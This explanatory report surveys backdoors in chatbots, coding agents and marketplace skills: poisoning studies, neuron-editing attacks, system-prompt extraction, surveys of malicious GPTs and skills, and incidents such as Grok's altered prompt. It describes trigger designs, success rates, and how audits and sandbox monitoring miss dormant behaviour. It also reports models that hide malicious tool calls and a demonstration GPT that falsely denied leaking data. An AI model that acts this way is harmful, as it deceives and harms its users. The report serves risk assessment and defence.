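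The 0.1 per cent share is about 600 times the share that the 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and kinds of poison, but a behaviour that an attacker would want may take much more poisoned text to implant than gibberish output does.

An attacker who wants to cheat the customers of one tax chatbot is more likely to poison its fine-tuning data than the web. Fine-tuning data is a more direct route because there is far less of it and builders may take it from strangers. Someone who poisoned web pages would have to wait for a developer to collect them and train on them, and the behaviour would then appear in every product built on that base model.

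In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn of this danger for coding agents and discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine. An attacker who poisons a dataset needs no access to the model, because the builder unknowingly plants the behaviour by training on it. With a poisoned checkpoint, the attacker has already altered the weights and only needs someone to adopt them.

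In *Malice in Agentland*, a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information with a success rate of over 80 per cent. Starting from a base model that already contained a backdoor also worked, and an honest tax firm could do this unknowingly by downloading such a model. A third method worked through the environment in which an agent's training examples are produced, so a builder who trusts everyone handling its dataset may still end up with poisoned data.

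An agent that calls tools can carry out a harmful action alongside a useful one. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned open-weight agents on a mixture of clean and poisoned conversations. Two of the models made the malicious call in 99.6 and 99.7 per cent of triggered conversations. About 96 or 97 per cent of the time, they made it alongside the call the user wanted, so the user still got a result. Their written replies never mentioned the malicious call. On ordinary requests, they chose the right call 88.0 and 89.3 per cent of the time, about as often as agents trained only on clean conversations.

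The same two models also made the malicious call in 0.3 and 0.6 per cent of conversations without the trigger. At those rates, a chatbot with 10,000 conversations a day would make 30 to 60 unexplained calls daily. A deployer who keeps logs and reads them would have a fair chance of noticing.

A small firm can afford the computing equipment for such attacks. *Kerkoporta* (Syros and colleagues, 2026) plants harmful tool calls in coding agents by fine-tuning them on about 2,400 correctly solved tasks, then applying reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 tasks. For models with 4 and 9 billion weights, the reinforcement learning needed only four data-centre graphics chips. The study also distinguishes issuing a harmful call from carrying out a successful attack, because a model can respond to the trigger with a garbled command that does nothing.

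### Triggers in ordinary correspondence

Two studies from 2026 used triggers that could turn up in normal correspondence.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) imagine a company that gets a model from an online platform and uses it to process customers' support tickets. The attacker must have published that model and be able to send the company a ticket, as any customer can. The trigger is a writing style. When a ticket contains sentences in that style, the model drafts a normal answer but adds a sentence recommending the attacker's website. Staff may then send the answer to other customers or save it as a template.

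The team fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on general questions and answers. They then tested the models on 200 support tickets, none of which were used in training, so the attacker would not need to know how a buyer planned to use the model. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the four models.

| Style used as trigger | Attack success rate | False activations |
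|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 97.0–100% | 1.0–2.5% |
| Shakespearean | 94.0–98.5% | 0.5–3.5% |
| Poetic | 93.5–100% | 3.0–17.0% |
| Informal | 81.5–92.0% | 2.0–9.5% |
| Legal | 88.0–97.5% | 11.0–73.5% |
| Step-by-step | 86.5–100% | 2.5–36.5% |

Biblical language worked best as a trigger, although most clerks would notice it in a support ticket. Legal and step-by-step writing are more plausible in a ticket, but they produced far more false activations in some models. With legal style as the trigger, Llama 3.1 added the link to 73.5 per cent of ordinary tickets, too many for an attacker to keep the behaviour secret for long. The rate may be so high because ordinary tickets are already rather formal.

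For comparison, the team also tried an older kind of trigger, text that ChatGPT had reworded. DeepSeek-14B then nearly always advertised, inserting the link in 98.5 per cent of tickets with the trigger and 97.5 per cent of those without it.

The biblical trigger did little harm to the quality of replies. A score from 0 to 1 that compares replies with reference answers changed by at most 0.014 and rose in two of the four models. But planting the behaviour was harder than it looks from the table. After ordinary fine-tuning, five of the six styles worked no more than 11 per cent of the time when the team tested Llama 3.1 on general questions. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every word of a reply equal weight, so one added sentence in a long answer has little influence on the training. The team had to make the training concentrate on that sentence, which raised success for the same five styles to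 between 63 and 94 per cent.

In the other study, a user in distress activates the backdoor without knowing it. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) assume that two people working for the attacker join a project that collects counselling conversations, one as the client and one as the counsellor. The two have no access to the model, but they write conversations in which the counsellor recommends medication when the client expresses despair. An honest developer then fine-tunes a model on these conversations along with everyone else's.

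The team tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen2 model with 7 billion, each on two Chinese conversation datasets. In the simplest version of the attack, the model had to name a particular antidepressant immediately after the trigger. With 500 poisoned conversations, it did so in 82 to 92 per cent of cases, and the false activation rate was at most 0.16 per cent. In a slower version, the model had to comfort the user first, then bring up treatment, and name a drug only in its third reply. It completed this sequence 57 to 66 per cent of the time. In both versions, the attacked models scored close to clean models on ordinary counselling.

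However, 500 poisoned conversations is a lot for two people to add unnoticed to the smaller collection, which contains only 2,382 genuine ones. With 100 poisoned conversations, the simplest attack worked only 8 to 19 per cent of the time.

In the most ambitious version, the conversation continued for 15 replies with a simulated user who might hesitate or resist. With 500 poisoned conversations, 75 to 93 per cent of replies steered the user towards professional help or medication. But it is usually appropriate for a counselling chatbot to tell a desperate person to see a professional, and clean models given the same conversation histories steered the user the same way in 43 to 67 per cent of replies. The backdoor accounted for a difference of only 8 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the collection.

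Most of this difference came in the early replies. For Llama 3 on the larger collection, it averaged 56 points over the first three replies and 5 points over the last five. For Qwen2, it fell from 40 points to minus 6. A clean model also tends to keep discussing treatment once it has come up, so the backdoor's main effect was to bring up the subject sooner. GPT-4o helped write the poisoned conversations and judge the results, so some of the measured success may reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

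A test in mathematics tutoring is easier to interpret because the planted behaviour was plainly wrong. The model was meant to endorse a pupil's incorrect solution when the trigger appeared. The immediate version of the attack succeeded in 98.7 per cent of cases on 76 new problems.

### Editing a handful of neurons

All these attacks teach the model by example. Lazarus, a method that Microsoft researchers published in November 2026, instead changes a few of the weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted working backdoors by rewriting fewer than ten neurons. Severi also worked on *Trained to betray*, so the two Microsoft studies are not entirely independent.

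A neuron in these models is a small unit that takes in the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and may add something to it. The neuron combines the state with its own weights to get a score, z. A gate then turns this into z/(1 + e^−z). A score of 10 passes through almost unchanged (the gate is open), while a score of −10 becomes about −0.0005 (the gate is closed), so the neuron adds almost nothing. When the gate is open, the neuron's contribution makes some continuations of the text more likely and others less likely.

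Some neurons contribute so little that silencing 128 of them in the final layer of Qwen3.6-27B or Nemotron-Terminal-8B caused little average change in predictions on normal text. Lazarus assigns one of these dormant neurons to each short piece of text in the attacker's command. It rewrites the neuron's weights so that it activates only after the trigger has appeared and the earlier pieces of the command are in place. The neuron then pushes the model towards producing the next piece. A few neurons activating in sequence make the model write out the whole command.

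The attacker has to be able to alter the weights before someone deploys the model, and could be a volunteer who republishes open-weight models or an employee of the original developer. The attacker doesn't need to control the agent's software or system prompt, and needs much less computing power than fine-tuning takes. The researchers could calculate the new weights directly, but for some models this disturbed ordinary predictions. A few hundred training steps on the edited neurons alone largely solved this problem and gave the best results.

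A short command can do a lot of damage because it can download and run a much longer program. How much damage it does depends on what the agent has permission to do on the user's computer.

Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, using only 23 example sessions. The model then produced the complete command in at least 98.8 per cent of tests with the trigger. It never did so in more than 2,000 tests without the trigger, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 700. They call Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B equally vulnerable, but Qwen was harder to alter when the trigger appeared during the agent's work. In those tests, editing six neurons worked 51.0 per cent of the time with 23 example sessions and 83.7 per cent with 2,393.

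The edited models remained nearly as capable as the originals. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy fell by zero to about four percentage points. On 88 command-line tasks, the original completed 41 and each of two edited versions completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so the gap of four could be chance. A buyer would need the original for comparison to notice any gap.

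These attack rates come from recorded sessions. The software supplied the earlier text and checked whether the model would predict each piece of a harmless test command, so the rates do not measure how often agents ran a command on their own. A real attacker would also have to match the format that the victim's agent program accepts. When the team tried to make one edit of Qwen work with several programs, the edited model produced the right output 74.8 per cent of the time for one program, 26.2 per cent for another, and 40.0 per cent for a third, whose format had not been among the examples.

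Lazarus also writes the same text every time. This suits a computer command, but the tax firm wants to give each customer different bad advice. The firm could perhaps use Lazarus to insert a short recommendation for its paid review, but it would still have to fine-tune the model to leave out the relevant credit in each case.

According to Zeng and colleagues, Anthropic's AI coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, discovered in February 2026 that dormant neurons could be edited and chained together in this way. The researchers reported the discovery to security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, then spent months developing the attack and ways to detect it from the pattern it leaves in the weights.

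### How the attacks compare

Most of these attacks worked well when the trigger was present and rarely activated without it, but they require very different kinds of access. The table compares four designs for which researchers measured success, false activations and the effect on the model's ordinary work.

| Study | Who could carry it out | Attack success rate | False activations | Effect on ordinary work |
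|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SilentCall* | Someone who controls part of the fine-tuning data | 99.6–99.7% | 0.3–0.6% | About the same accuracy as clean training |
| Wei and colleagues, biblical style | Someone who publishes the model and can send it tickets | 97.0–100% | 1.0–2.5% | Reply score changed by at most 0.014 |
| Xia and colleagues, immediate version | Two contributors of training conversations | 82–92% | 0–0.16% | Counselling scores the same or slightly higher |
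| Zeng and colleagues | Someone who can alter the weights | 98.8–99.7% (Nemotron), 51.0–83.7% (Qwen) | None observed | Qwen completed 37 tasks instead of 41 |

The success rates can't be used to rank the methods, because each study counted a different behaviour as success. Naming a drug to a desperate person is a more serious failure than adding a link to a ticket, and predicting a command in a recorded session is easier than carrying out a theft. The rates also cover only the designs and settings that the researchers chose to test. Wei and colleagues had failures with ordinary fine-tuning, so an attacker may also need several attempts.

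The column on access matters most to an outsider. The tax firm controls its own training data and weights, so it can use any of the methods and test the result before selling it. Someone who poisons a dataset has much less control, because the developer may discard the bad examples or mix in so much good data that the model never learns the behaviour. Editing the weights of an open model removes that uncertainty, but the attacker then needs people to download that copy.

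Choosing a larger model doesn't reliably protect the buyer. Larger models kept their planted behaviour better in *Sleeper Agents*, and poisoned pretraining text worked better on them in the Qwen3 experiments. With Lazarus, the larger Qwen model was harder to alter than Nemotron, but the two models also differ in other ways.

These figures don't show how likely a particular chatbot is to contain a backdoor, because the researchers planted the behaviours themselves and knew the triggers. The low cost of planting makes real cases more plausible, but a dishonest builder whose instructions nobody reads can often get the same result by typing a sentence into the system prompt. To find out how often builders do either, someone has to examine the chatbots and models they publish.

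## Studies of what is on the marketplaces

The largest surveys cover custom GPTs and skills, which outsiders can at least find in a public listing. Researchers counted products that break a platform's rules, reveal their instructions or install malware. They did not set out to count backdoors, so the figures include a hidden conditional behaviour only if it also did one of those things.

### GPTs that advertise their misuse

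The GPT Store has never offered a full list of its contents, and its homepage displayed only about 200 GPTs. For *GPTracker* (2025), Shen, Shen and colleagues therefore searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and recorded every GPT returned. They repeated this every two weeks from March to October 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs.

The team could not see the system prompts, so it worked from names, descriptions and the sample questions that builders offer to new users. GPT-4o mini scored these texts against 11 kinds of forbidden use, such as fraud and malware. Two researchers then reviewed the 3,166 GPTs that scored above a cut-off and kept only those that both judged to be misused. That left 2,051, or 0.27 per cent of the collection.

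These builders more or less stated a forbidden purpose in public. The team classed 710 of the GPTs as illegal activity, 544 as fraud and 338 as economic harm, a category that included betting advice. One builder published 97 GPTs in four hours, all meant to get AI-written text past detectors. People who open a GPT like that generally know what it is for, and the likely victim is somebody else, such as a teacher. The tax firm's chatbot, by contrast, has an innocent description and its victim is the user, so it would have been among the other 753,246.

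The figure of 2,051 is probably too low, even as a count of open misuse. The researchers chose the cut-off by testing it on 459 GPTs that had scored at least 0.5 out of 1, and it caught 83 per cent of the misused ones among them. They did not check GPTs with lower scores, so the number of misused ones in that group is unknown. Shen and colleagues report that an earlier manual review of 1,000 GPTs, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), found eight misused ones. That is 0.8 per cent, three times the later rate, although eight cases are too few for a precise estimate and the reviewers picked the 1,000 to cover a wide range of functions.

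Shen and colleagues also looked for builders who conceal their purpose. They extracted 26,275 web domains from the listings and checked them with VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of more than 90 security vendors. At least four vendors rated each of 50 domains malicious, and these domains appeared on 446 GPTs. One builder had made 21 GPTs with a link to a harmless-looking domain that forwarded visitors to a phishing site. Another had made 80, on subjects from logo design to AI news, and users had interacted with them 139,435 times. These builders deceived users through links shown beside the chatbots, not through the chatbots' behaviour.

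The team also used VirusTotal to scan the outside services that GPTs call while answering. It flagged none of the 90 links from misused GPTs and none of the 500 from ordinary ones. But scanning a domain cannot show what a service will return for a particular request. The tax firm's server, which shortens the list of credits only when someone mentions foreign income, would have passed the scan.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not detect a GPT that neither states a bad purpose nor links to a bad domain. To find one, they would have had to talk to every GPT, and they estimated that asking each one a single question would take four to six years under OpenAI's usage limits. That estimate looks too high, since four accounts sending 40 prompts every three hours would need about 20 months. But a tester needed nearly 3,200 questions to be fairly sure of noticing the foreign-income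 rule, and asking every GPT that many would take the same four accounts more than 5,000 years.

### GPTs that break the rules when asked

Rodriguez and colleagues questioned only 782 GPTs, which they found by searching the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". Their results therefore describe three areas in which violations were likely. They sent each GPT five direct requests for something OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a GPT failed if even one answer broke the policies. By this standard, 459 GPTs, or 58.7 per cent, failed. The failure rate was 98.0 per cent for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4 per cent for cybersecurity ones.

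This is more than 200 times the rate that Shen and colleagues found, but dishonest builders account for very little of the difference. One popular GPT, advertised for searching and summarising documents, failed because it wrote a university essay on request. The base model would often have failed too. The researchers were able to put 688 of the question sets to GPT-4 without customisation. Custom GPTs had failed on 382 of these sets, and GPT-4 failed on 348 of the same 382. Customisation might explain the other 34 failures, but GPT-4 also failed in 14 cases where the custom version had passed, so some of the disagreement is probably chance.

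An auditor could use the same comparison to look for planted behaviour. If a custom chatbot and its base model answer a question differently each time the auditor repeats it, something the builder added must be the cause. The comparison only helps if one of the questions contains the trigger. Writing the questions and judging the answers cost the team $10.06 for all 782 GPTs, so money is not the main obstacle.

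The two teams got very different results when they reported their findings. Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 GPTs in September 2024, and 1,316 were gone two weeks later, though five builders had made replacements for GPTs that OpenAI had removed. Rodriguez and colleagues got a reply directing them to report each GPT through a public form, which they considered unworkable for so many. Seven of their GPTs disappeared over the next two weeks.

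### Recovering instructions that builders hide

Many builders regard their instructions as a trade secret, and several teams have tested whether users can extract them simply by chatting. In *A First Look at GPT Apps*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the 10,000 most popular GPTs and found nearly 90 per cent of system prompts easy to obtain. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) used a random sample, which is a better guide to the store as a whole. They drew 5 per cent of a collection of some 349,000 GPTs and extracted the instructions from about 92 per cent of the 14,904 they could still reach.

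Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tried to extract the instructions from a sample of 10,000 GPTs, balanced between heavily used and little-used ones. A plain request worked on 9,515 of them, and disguising the request as another task raised the total to 98.8 per cent. For about half of the remaining hundred or so, the researchers could reconstruct the instructions from a longer conversation.

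These teams present the leaks as a weakness, because a competitor can copy a builder's work. The leaks also help anyone checking a chatbot on users' behalf. An auditor who asks in the right way can often read instructions that the platform hides from users, and doing so takes one conversation instead of thousands of test questions. If the tax firm wrote its rule about foreign income in the system prompt, the auditor would have a good chance of seeing it without having to guess the trigger.

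However, the auditor could not be sure that the text was complete. Wei, Zhao and colleagues noticed that some GPTs disclosed most of their instructions but left out the part about keeping them secret. A dishonest builder could have the model leave out the foreign-income rule in the same way.

Neither of the team's checks on the recovered text would expose such an omission. The team asked 500 GPTs for their instructions three times in different ways, and for about 80 per cent the answers were more than 90 per cent alike on most measures. This is good evidence that the models were not inventing the text, but a model told to omit a sentence may omit it every time. The team also rebuilt 50 GPTs from recovered instructions and put the originals' sample questions to both versions. On a measure of similar meaning where 1 is a perfect match, the copies' answers scored 0.814 against the originals'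 answers, while two sets of answers from the originals scored 0.825 against each other. If the sample questions never mention foreign income, a copy that lacks the rule will answer them just as well.

Builders can also make a GPT's instructions harder to extract. Wei, Zhao and colleagues found wording meant to protect the instructions in 2,157 of the GPTs they examined. The simplest requests still worked on 77.5 per cent of these, and only 2.5 per cent revealed nothing. Longer protective passages with worked examples of how to refuse did better than a bare order to keep the text confidential. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, extracted the instructions of over 80 per cent of the top-ranked GPTs they attacked, then rebuilt some of them with protective wording and found that this made extraction harder. Honest builders have a commercial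 reason to use such wording, so an auditor cannot treat a GPT's refusal to disclose its instructions as a sign of wrongdoing.

Users can also extract the contents of uploaded files and custom tool descriptions. Wu and colleagues obtained these in every case they tried, so a rule deep inside a long document may still be recoverable. A tool's description lists the data that the GPT sends to an outside service. Wei, Zhao and colleagues used these descriptions to examine 1,568 GPTs connected to outside services, and found that 738 passed on what users typed and eight collected personal details they did not need. Questioning the chatbot cannot reveal what the service does with the data.

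Wei, Zhao and colleagues obtained roughly 9,900 sets of instructions and analysed them for protective wording, copying between builders and unnecessary data collection. They did not report searching for rules that work against the user. Such a search would give a first estimate of how many GPTs contained a planted rule in readable form. It would now have to use saved text, because OpenAI is retiring the GPTs.

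### From 98,380 skills to 157

A malicious skill can do more direct damage than a GPT, because its scripts run on the user's computer with the user's permissions. By January 2026, three months after skills appeared in Anthropic's Claude Code, community registries listed tens of thousands of them, generally without vetting. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two of these registries and narrowed them down in three stages.

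They began with static screening, which means examining a skill without running it. Software searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords or sends data to an outside address. GPT-5.2 also read the instructions, because an order to deceive the user can be worded in ways that a search for fixed phrases would miss. This stage flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4 per cent.

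The team then ran each suspect skill three to five times, with different inputs and a 60-second limit, on an isolated system containing fake passwords. They recorded which files the skill opened and which connections it made. Of these skills, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake passwords to an outside server.

Two researchers then independently reviewed the code of those 762 skills and compared the recorded behaviour with the public description. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought deliberate abuse was at least probable. They confirmed 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that scanners flag as suspicious, such as password managers and security-testing programs.

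The 157 skills are 0.16 per cent of the original collection, or one in 627. A single actor published 85 of them (54.1 per cent), all from one template. This actor impersonated 85 different brands and assured users that their passwords were safe while installing malicious software. Without these 85 skills, the rate falls to 0.07 per cent, so the headline figure depends heavily on whether one actor was using these registries that month.

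Most of the harmful content was in plain language. Liu and colleagues found 632 harmful elements in the 157 skills, and 84.2 per cent of them were in the file of instructions that the agent reads. One email skill contained an instruction to copy outgoing messages to an attacker without asking or telling the user. A person who read that file would have understood it at once, but people install skills for the agent to read. The registries removed all 157 skills after the team reported them.

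### How precise was each kind of screening?

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are malicious. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6 per cent for their whole process and at most 1.1 per cent for the best tool they tried that uses only static screening. A reviewer who relied on that tool alone would have to clear about 90 skills for each one confirmed as malicious. The team's own static stage was somewhat more precise, at 3.7 per cent (157 of the 4,287 skills it flagged).

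The gap is real, but both headline figures need caution. The 99.6 per cent comes from a test on 300 skills. The team drew the malicious half from the 157 skills its process had already confirmed as malicious, and the harmless half from skills that had raised no flag in the static stage. This leaves out nearly all the hard cases. The team also reports an average of 0.6 false alarms per round over five rounds, or three in total. With 150 malicious skills, that gives a precision of at most 98 per cent.

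The 1.1 per cent has the opposite problem, because it counts every flagged skill outside the 157 as a false alarm, including any that would have done harm under conditions the team did not create.

### Ordinary malware behind a fake prerequisite

For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of 703 malicious skills from a registry called ClawHub. They started from public reports of malicious skills, looked for others by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from the version histories of the sites that hosted them. Two researchers checked each skill by hand. The team also generated 3,214 malicious skills to test detectors, but these don't show what criminals publish.

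Of the 703 skills, 607 (86.3 per cent) were presented as useful but came with an instruction to install a helper program first, and that program was malware. Some 247 of the 703 targeted cryptocurrency, and two accounts had published 569 of them. Guo and colleagues conclude that most of these attacks use existing methods in a new form. Criminals have long hidden malware in software that programmers download, and here an agent, or a user who trusts it, installs the malware.

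Only 12 skills, or 1.7 per cent, attacked the agent itself, by changing its goals, its identity or the order in which it obeys instructions. One made the attacker's code run at the start of every later session, even if the user never opened the skill again. These 12 skills are closer to the attacks in the experiments on hidden instructions, because the harm depends on how a model treats what it reads.

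The share of subtle attacks may be higher on the registry than in this collection. Guo and colleagues could only start from skills that somebody had already reported, and they gathered more of the same by following the accounts behind the reports. A crude theft of cryptocurrency gets noticed, but a skill that gave one customer in a thousand slightly worse advice would probably not have been reported.

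### Why the rates are not comparable

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 GPTs found with common search words | Forbidden purpose in the public listing | 0.27% |
| Shen and colleagues | The same GPTs | Link to a malicious domain | 0.06% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 GPTs found with words that suggest misuse | At least one of five answers broke policy | 58.7% |
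| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills on two registries | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill and by two reviewers | 0.16% |
| Guo and colleagues | 703 skills chosen because they were malicious | Type of attack | No rate |

The table's rates of 58.7 per cent for GPTs and 0.16 per cent for skills can't be used to compare how dangerous the two were or to estimate a buyer's risk. A GPT that gives betting tips and a skill that steals passwords each count as one case. The samples also differ, because Rodriguez and colleagues searched where violations were common, while Liu and colleagues took everything the registries listed. The MalSkillBench collection has no rate because it contains no harmless skills found in the same way.

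Figures for skills alone vary widely with the standard of proof and the marketplace. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier survey that flagged 26.1 per cent of skills as potentially risky and a commercial scanner that rated 10.7 per cent as critical. Their own static stage flagged 4.4 per cent, and their full process confirmed 0.16 per cent. Guo and colleagues cite a count by the security company Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub. That is 1.9 per cent, about 12 times the rate on the two registries Liu and colleagues studied, but criminals had run large campaigns on ClawHub.

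All these rates are shares of listings, but users do not choose listings at random. Shen and colleagues found that 89 per cent of ordinary GPTs had 100 interactions or fewer, while one misused GPT had 300,000. The nurse's chance of encountering a malicious product depends much more on which products are popular, or on what the payroll company recommends, than on the share of bad listings.

The figures for skills are also becoming outdated. When Liu and colleagues looked at the registries again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

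### How many of the behaviours were conditional?

Very few of the confirmed cases clearly fit the definition of a backdoor. Shen and colleagues describe none among the GPTs. Liu and colleagues describe two skills that stayed dormant until they received a codeword, and a third that fetched a second program only under certain conditions, such as outside working hours or on a machine in live commercial use.

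The 157 skills probably included more conditional ones. The two reviewers found that 115 skills had functions their public descriptions gave no hint of, and 18.4 per cent of those functions were conditional triggers. If each of the 115 had one hidden function, about 21 skills would have been conditional. Since a skill can have several, the true number could be higher or lower. The MalSkillBench figures do not help with this estimate, because Guo and colleagues classified skills by type of attack, harm and hiding place, but not by whether the attack depended on a trigger.

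Short tests are bound to miss most conditional behaviour. Suppose a skill misbehaves on one run in 100. Five runs then have a 4.9 per cent chance of catching it, so each such skill that a study confirms would imply about 20 on the registry. If it misbehaves on one run in 1,000, each confirmed case would imply about 200. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume that the runs are independent. Five runs within the same minute on the same machine give only one chance to meet a condition that depends on the date or the type of computer. The chance of triggering a behaviour that requires a secret codeword is practically zero, so the number of such skills cannot be estimated by multiplying the confirmed cases.

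To measure what they had missed, Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 413 of the 4,130 suspect skills they had not confirmed, and two researchers reviewed each one. The reviewers judged that 93.2 per cent contained malicious behaviour that had stayed dormant during the 60 seconds, 4.9 per cent were legitimate security tools, and 1.9 per cent were attacks that needed more than one session to unfold.

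If those judgements are right, the registries held about 3,850 dormant malicious skills and nearly 80 of the multi-session kind, in addition to the 157. The rate would be about 4.2 per cent instead of 0.16, and conditional behaviour would be the normal form of attack. But static screening would have been correct for about 95 per cent of the skills it flagged, which is very hard to reconcile with the team's case against it. It also fits badly with the previous stage, where the reviewers judged most of the 605 skills they rejected to be harmless tools. Most likely, the reviewers of the 413 applied a looser standard and labelled code dormant malware when it merely could have done harm under some condition. The figure of 157 is certainly a minimum, but the sample is not good enough to estimate the true number.

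The review also covered only skills that static screening had flagged, and the other 94,093 never went through the behavioural stage. When the team drew 150 supposedly harmless skills from this group for its precision test, the two reviewers disagreed about 12 and replaced them. Those 12 may not be malicious, but the disagreement suggests that even careful readers cannot always tell whether a skill is harmless.

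Running the skills for longer would still have missed some hidden behaviours. A skill reached the reviewers only if it did something that monitoring software can record, such as sending out a password or contacting an unexpected server. The tax firm's skill would do nothing of this kind, and its one sentence about foreign income would probably match none of the 14 patterns. Even if the team had run the skill anyway and asked about foreign income, the monitoring would have recorded only a polite answer, with nothing to mark it as suspicious.

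## Reported incidents and staged tests

As of early December 2026, news coverage and published security research appear to contain no confirmed case of a trigger-based backdoor in a custom chatbot used by the public. These sources could reveal a case like the tax firm's chatbot even if the surveys missed it, because a customer who lost money might complain and a journalist or security company might investigate. A confirmed case could still exist in a hard-to-find source, such as a court file.

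### What the lack of a confirmed case means

A backdoor becomes a confirmed case only if somebody notices the harm, works out that the bad advice depends on foreign income, finds evidence of intent, and publishes the findings. The nurse will probably just pay the bill, and the firm has every reason to withhold evidence of intent. A platform that discovers a planted rule can delete the chatbot without announcing why.

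If each backdoor has a chance p of becoming a publicly confirmed case, the chance that N backdoors produce none is (1 − p)^N. If p were one in ten, there would be a 4 per cent chance that 30 backdoors produced no confirmed case. If p were one in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 backdoors to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. Nobody knows p, and it is probably much lower for backdoors that give slightly worse tax advice than for those that steal passwords.

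If a popular custom chatbot had visibly harmed thousands of people, somebody would probably have reported it, so the lack of cases is better evidence against conspicuous behaviour than against subtle behaviour. Criminals may also have little use for backdoors while simpler methods work, and most of the malicious skills found on marketplaces were ordinary malware. Attackers don't seem to have adopted Lazarus, the newest method of altering weights, either. 송 (2026), in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, reported that nobody had observed it in real attacks.

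Liu and colleagues confirmed that two add-on skills contained behaviour triggered by a codeword. The table lists five other cases that resemble a backdoor in a custom chatbot, but each differs from one in some important way.

| Case | Effect on the public | Was the behaviour conditional? | Was it deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical GPT that leaked data, 2026 | None, because it was a demonstration | No | Yes, researchers built it |
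| Grok's altered system prompt, May 2025 | Users saw false statements for several hours | No | Somebody changed the prompt, but the motive is unknown |
| Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1, November 2025 | No documented victims | Yes, on average | Not shown |
| Skill that changed after review, June 2026 | 26,000 agents, by the testers' own count | It depended on when the testers made the change | Yes, as a test |
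| Cloned skills that became malicious, July 2026 | Unknown number of victims | Partly | Yes |

### Custom GPTs that researchers turned against their users

Researchers showed early on that a custom GPT could be built to steal from its users. SecurityWeek described one demonstration in which a GPT asked people for their login details and sent those details to an outside server.

A more recent demonstration got around one of OpenAI's main protections. A GPT is supposed to send data to an outside service only through an action, and the user first sees where the data will go and can refuse. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), from the security company Check Point's research team, describes a way to send data without this step. ChatGPT can run small programs in an isolated environment with no ordinary internet access, but the environment could still look up website addresses,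 and the researchers hid data in those look-ups. Because the model treated the environment as unable to send anything out, it neither resisted nor asked the user for permission.

To show what a dishonest builder could do with this flaw, the team built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described symptoms and asked for an interpretation. The GPT gave one, and the team's server received both the interpretation and the patient's identity. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, the chatbot confidently and falsely answered that it had not.

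OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. Before the fix, the tax firm could have used the flaw to collect the nurse's figures without connecting its GPT to any outside service.

The leak needed no special trigger, so it was not strictly a backdoor. A builder could presumably have added a trigger, because models reliably followed conditional rules in the experiments on instructions. The demonstration establishes that a GPT could secretly work against its user on the live platform, but not that any real builder made such a GPT.

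### The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt

The best-known case of hidden instructions affecting the public involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed because the claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes.

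xAI confirmed the cause itself. In a statement that The Decoder (2025) dates to 16 May, the company said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt early on the morning of the 14th. The change affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. According to the wording that IT-Online quotes, it directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", in violation of xAI's internal policies.

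xAI promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and add checks to stop employees from altering a prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. The second measure addressed a specific failure, since Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* explains that whoever edited the prompt had got around the existing review. It was also the second such episode that year. In February, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

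The behaviour was nearly the opposite of a backdoor. Grok raised South Africa with people who had asked about something else, which is probably why users found it within hours. If the same instruction had applied only to questions about South African politics, many readers might have mistaken the answers for ordinary bias or error, and xAI might have needed much longer to find the cause.

The intent behind the change is only partly established. An instruction to give a particular political answer is unlikely to be a typing mistake, and xAI's account attributes it to a person. But Neowin notes that the company did not disclose who was responsible, so outsiders cannot tell whether the person wanted to influence the public, embarrass the company or please someone within it. They also have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised.

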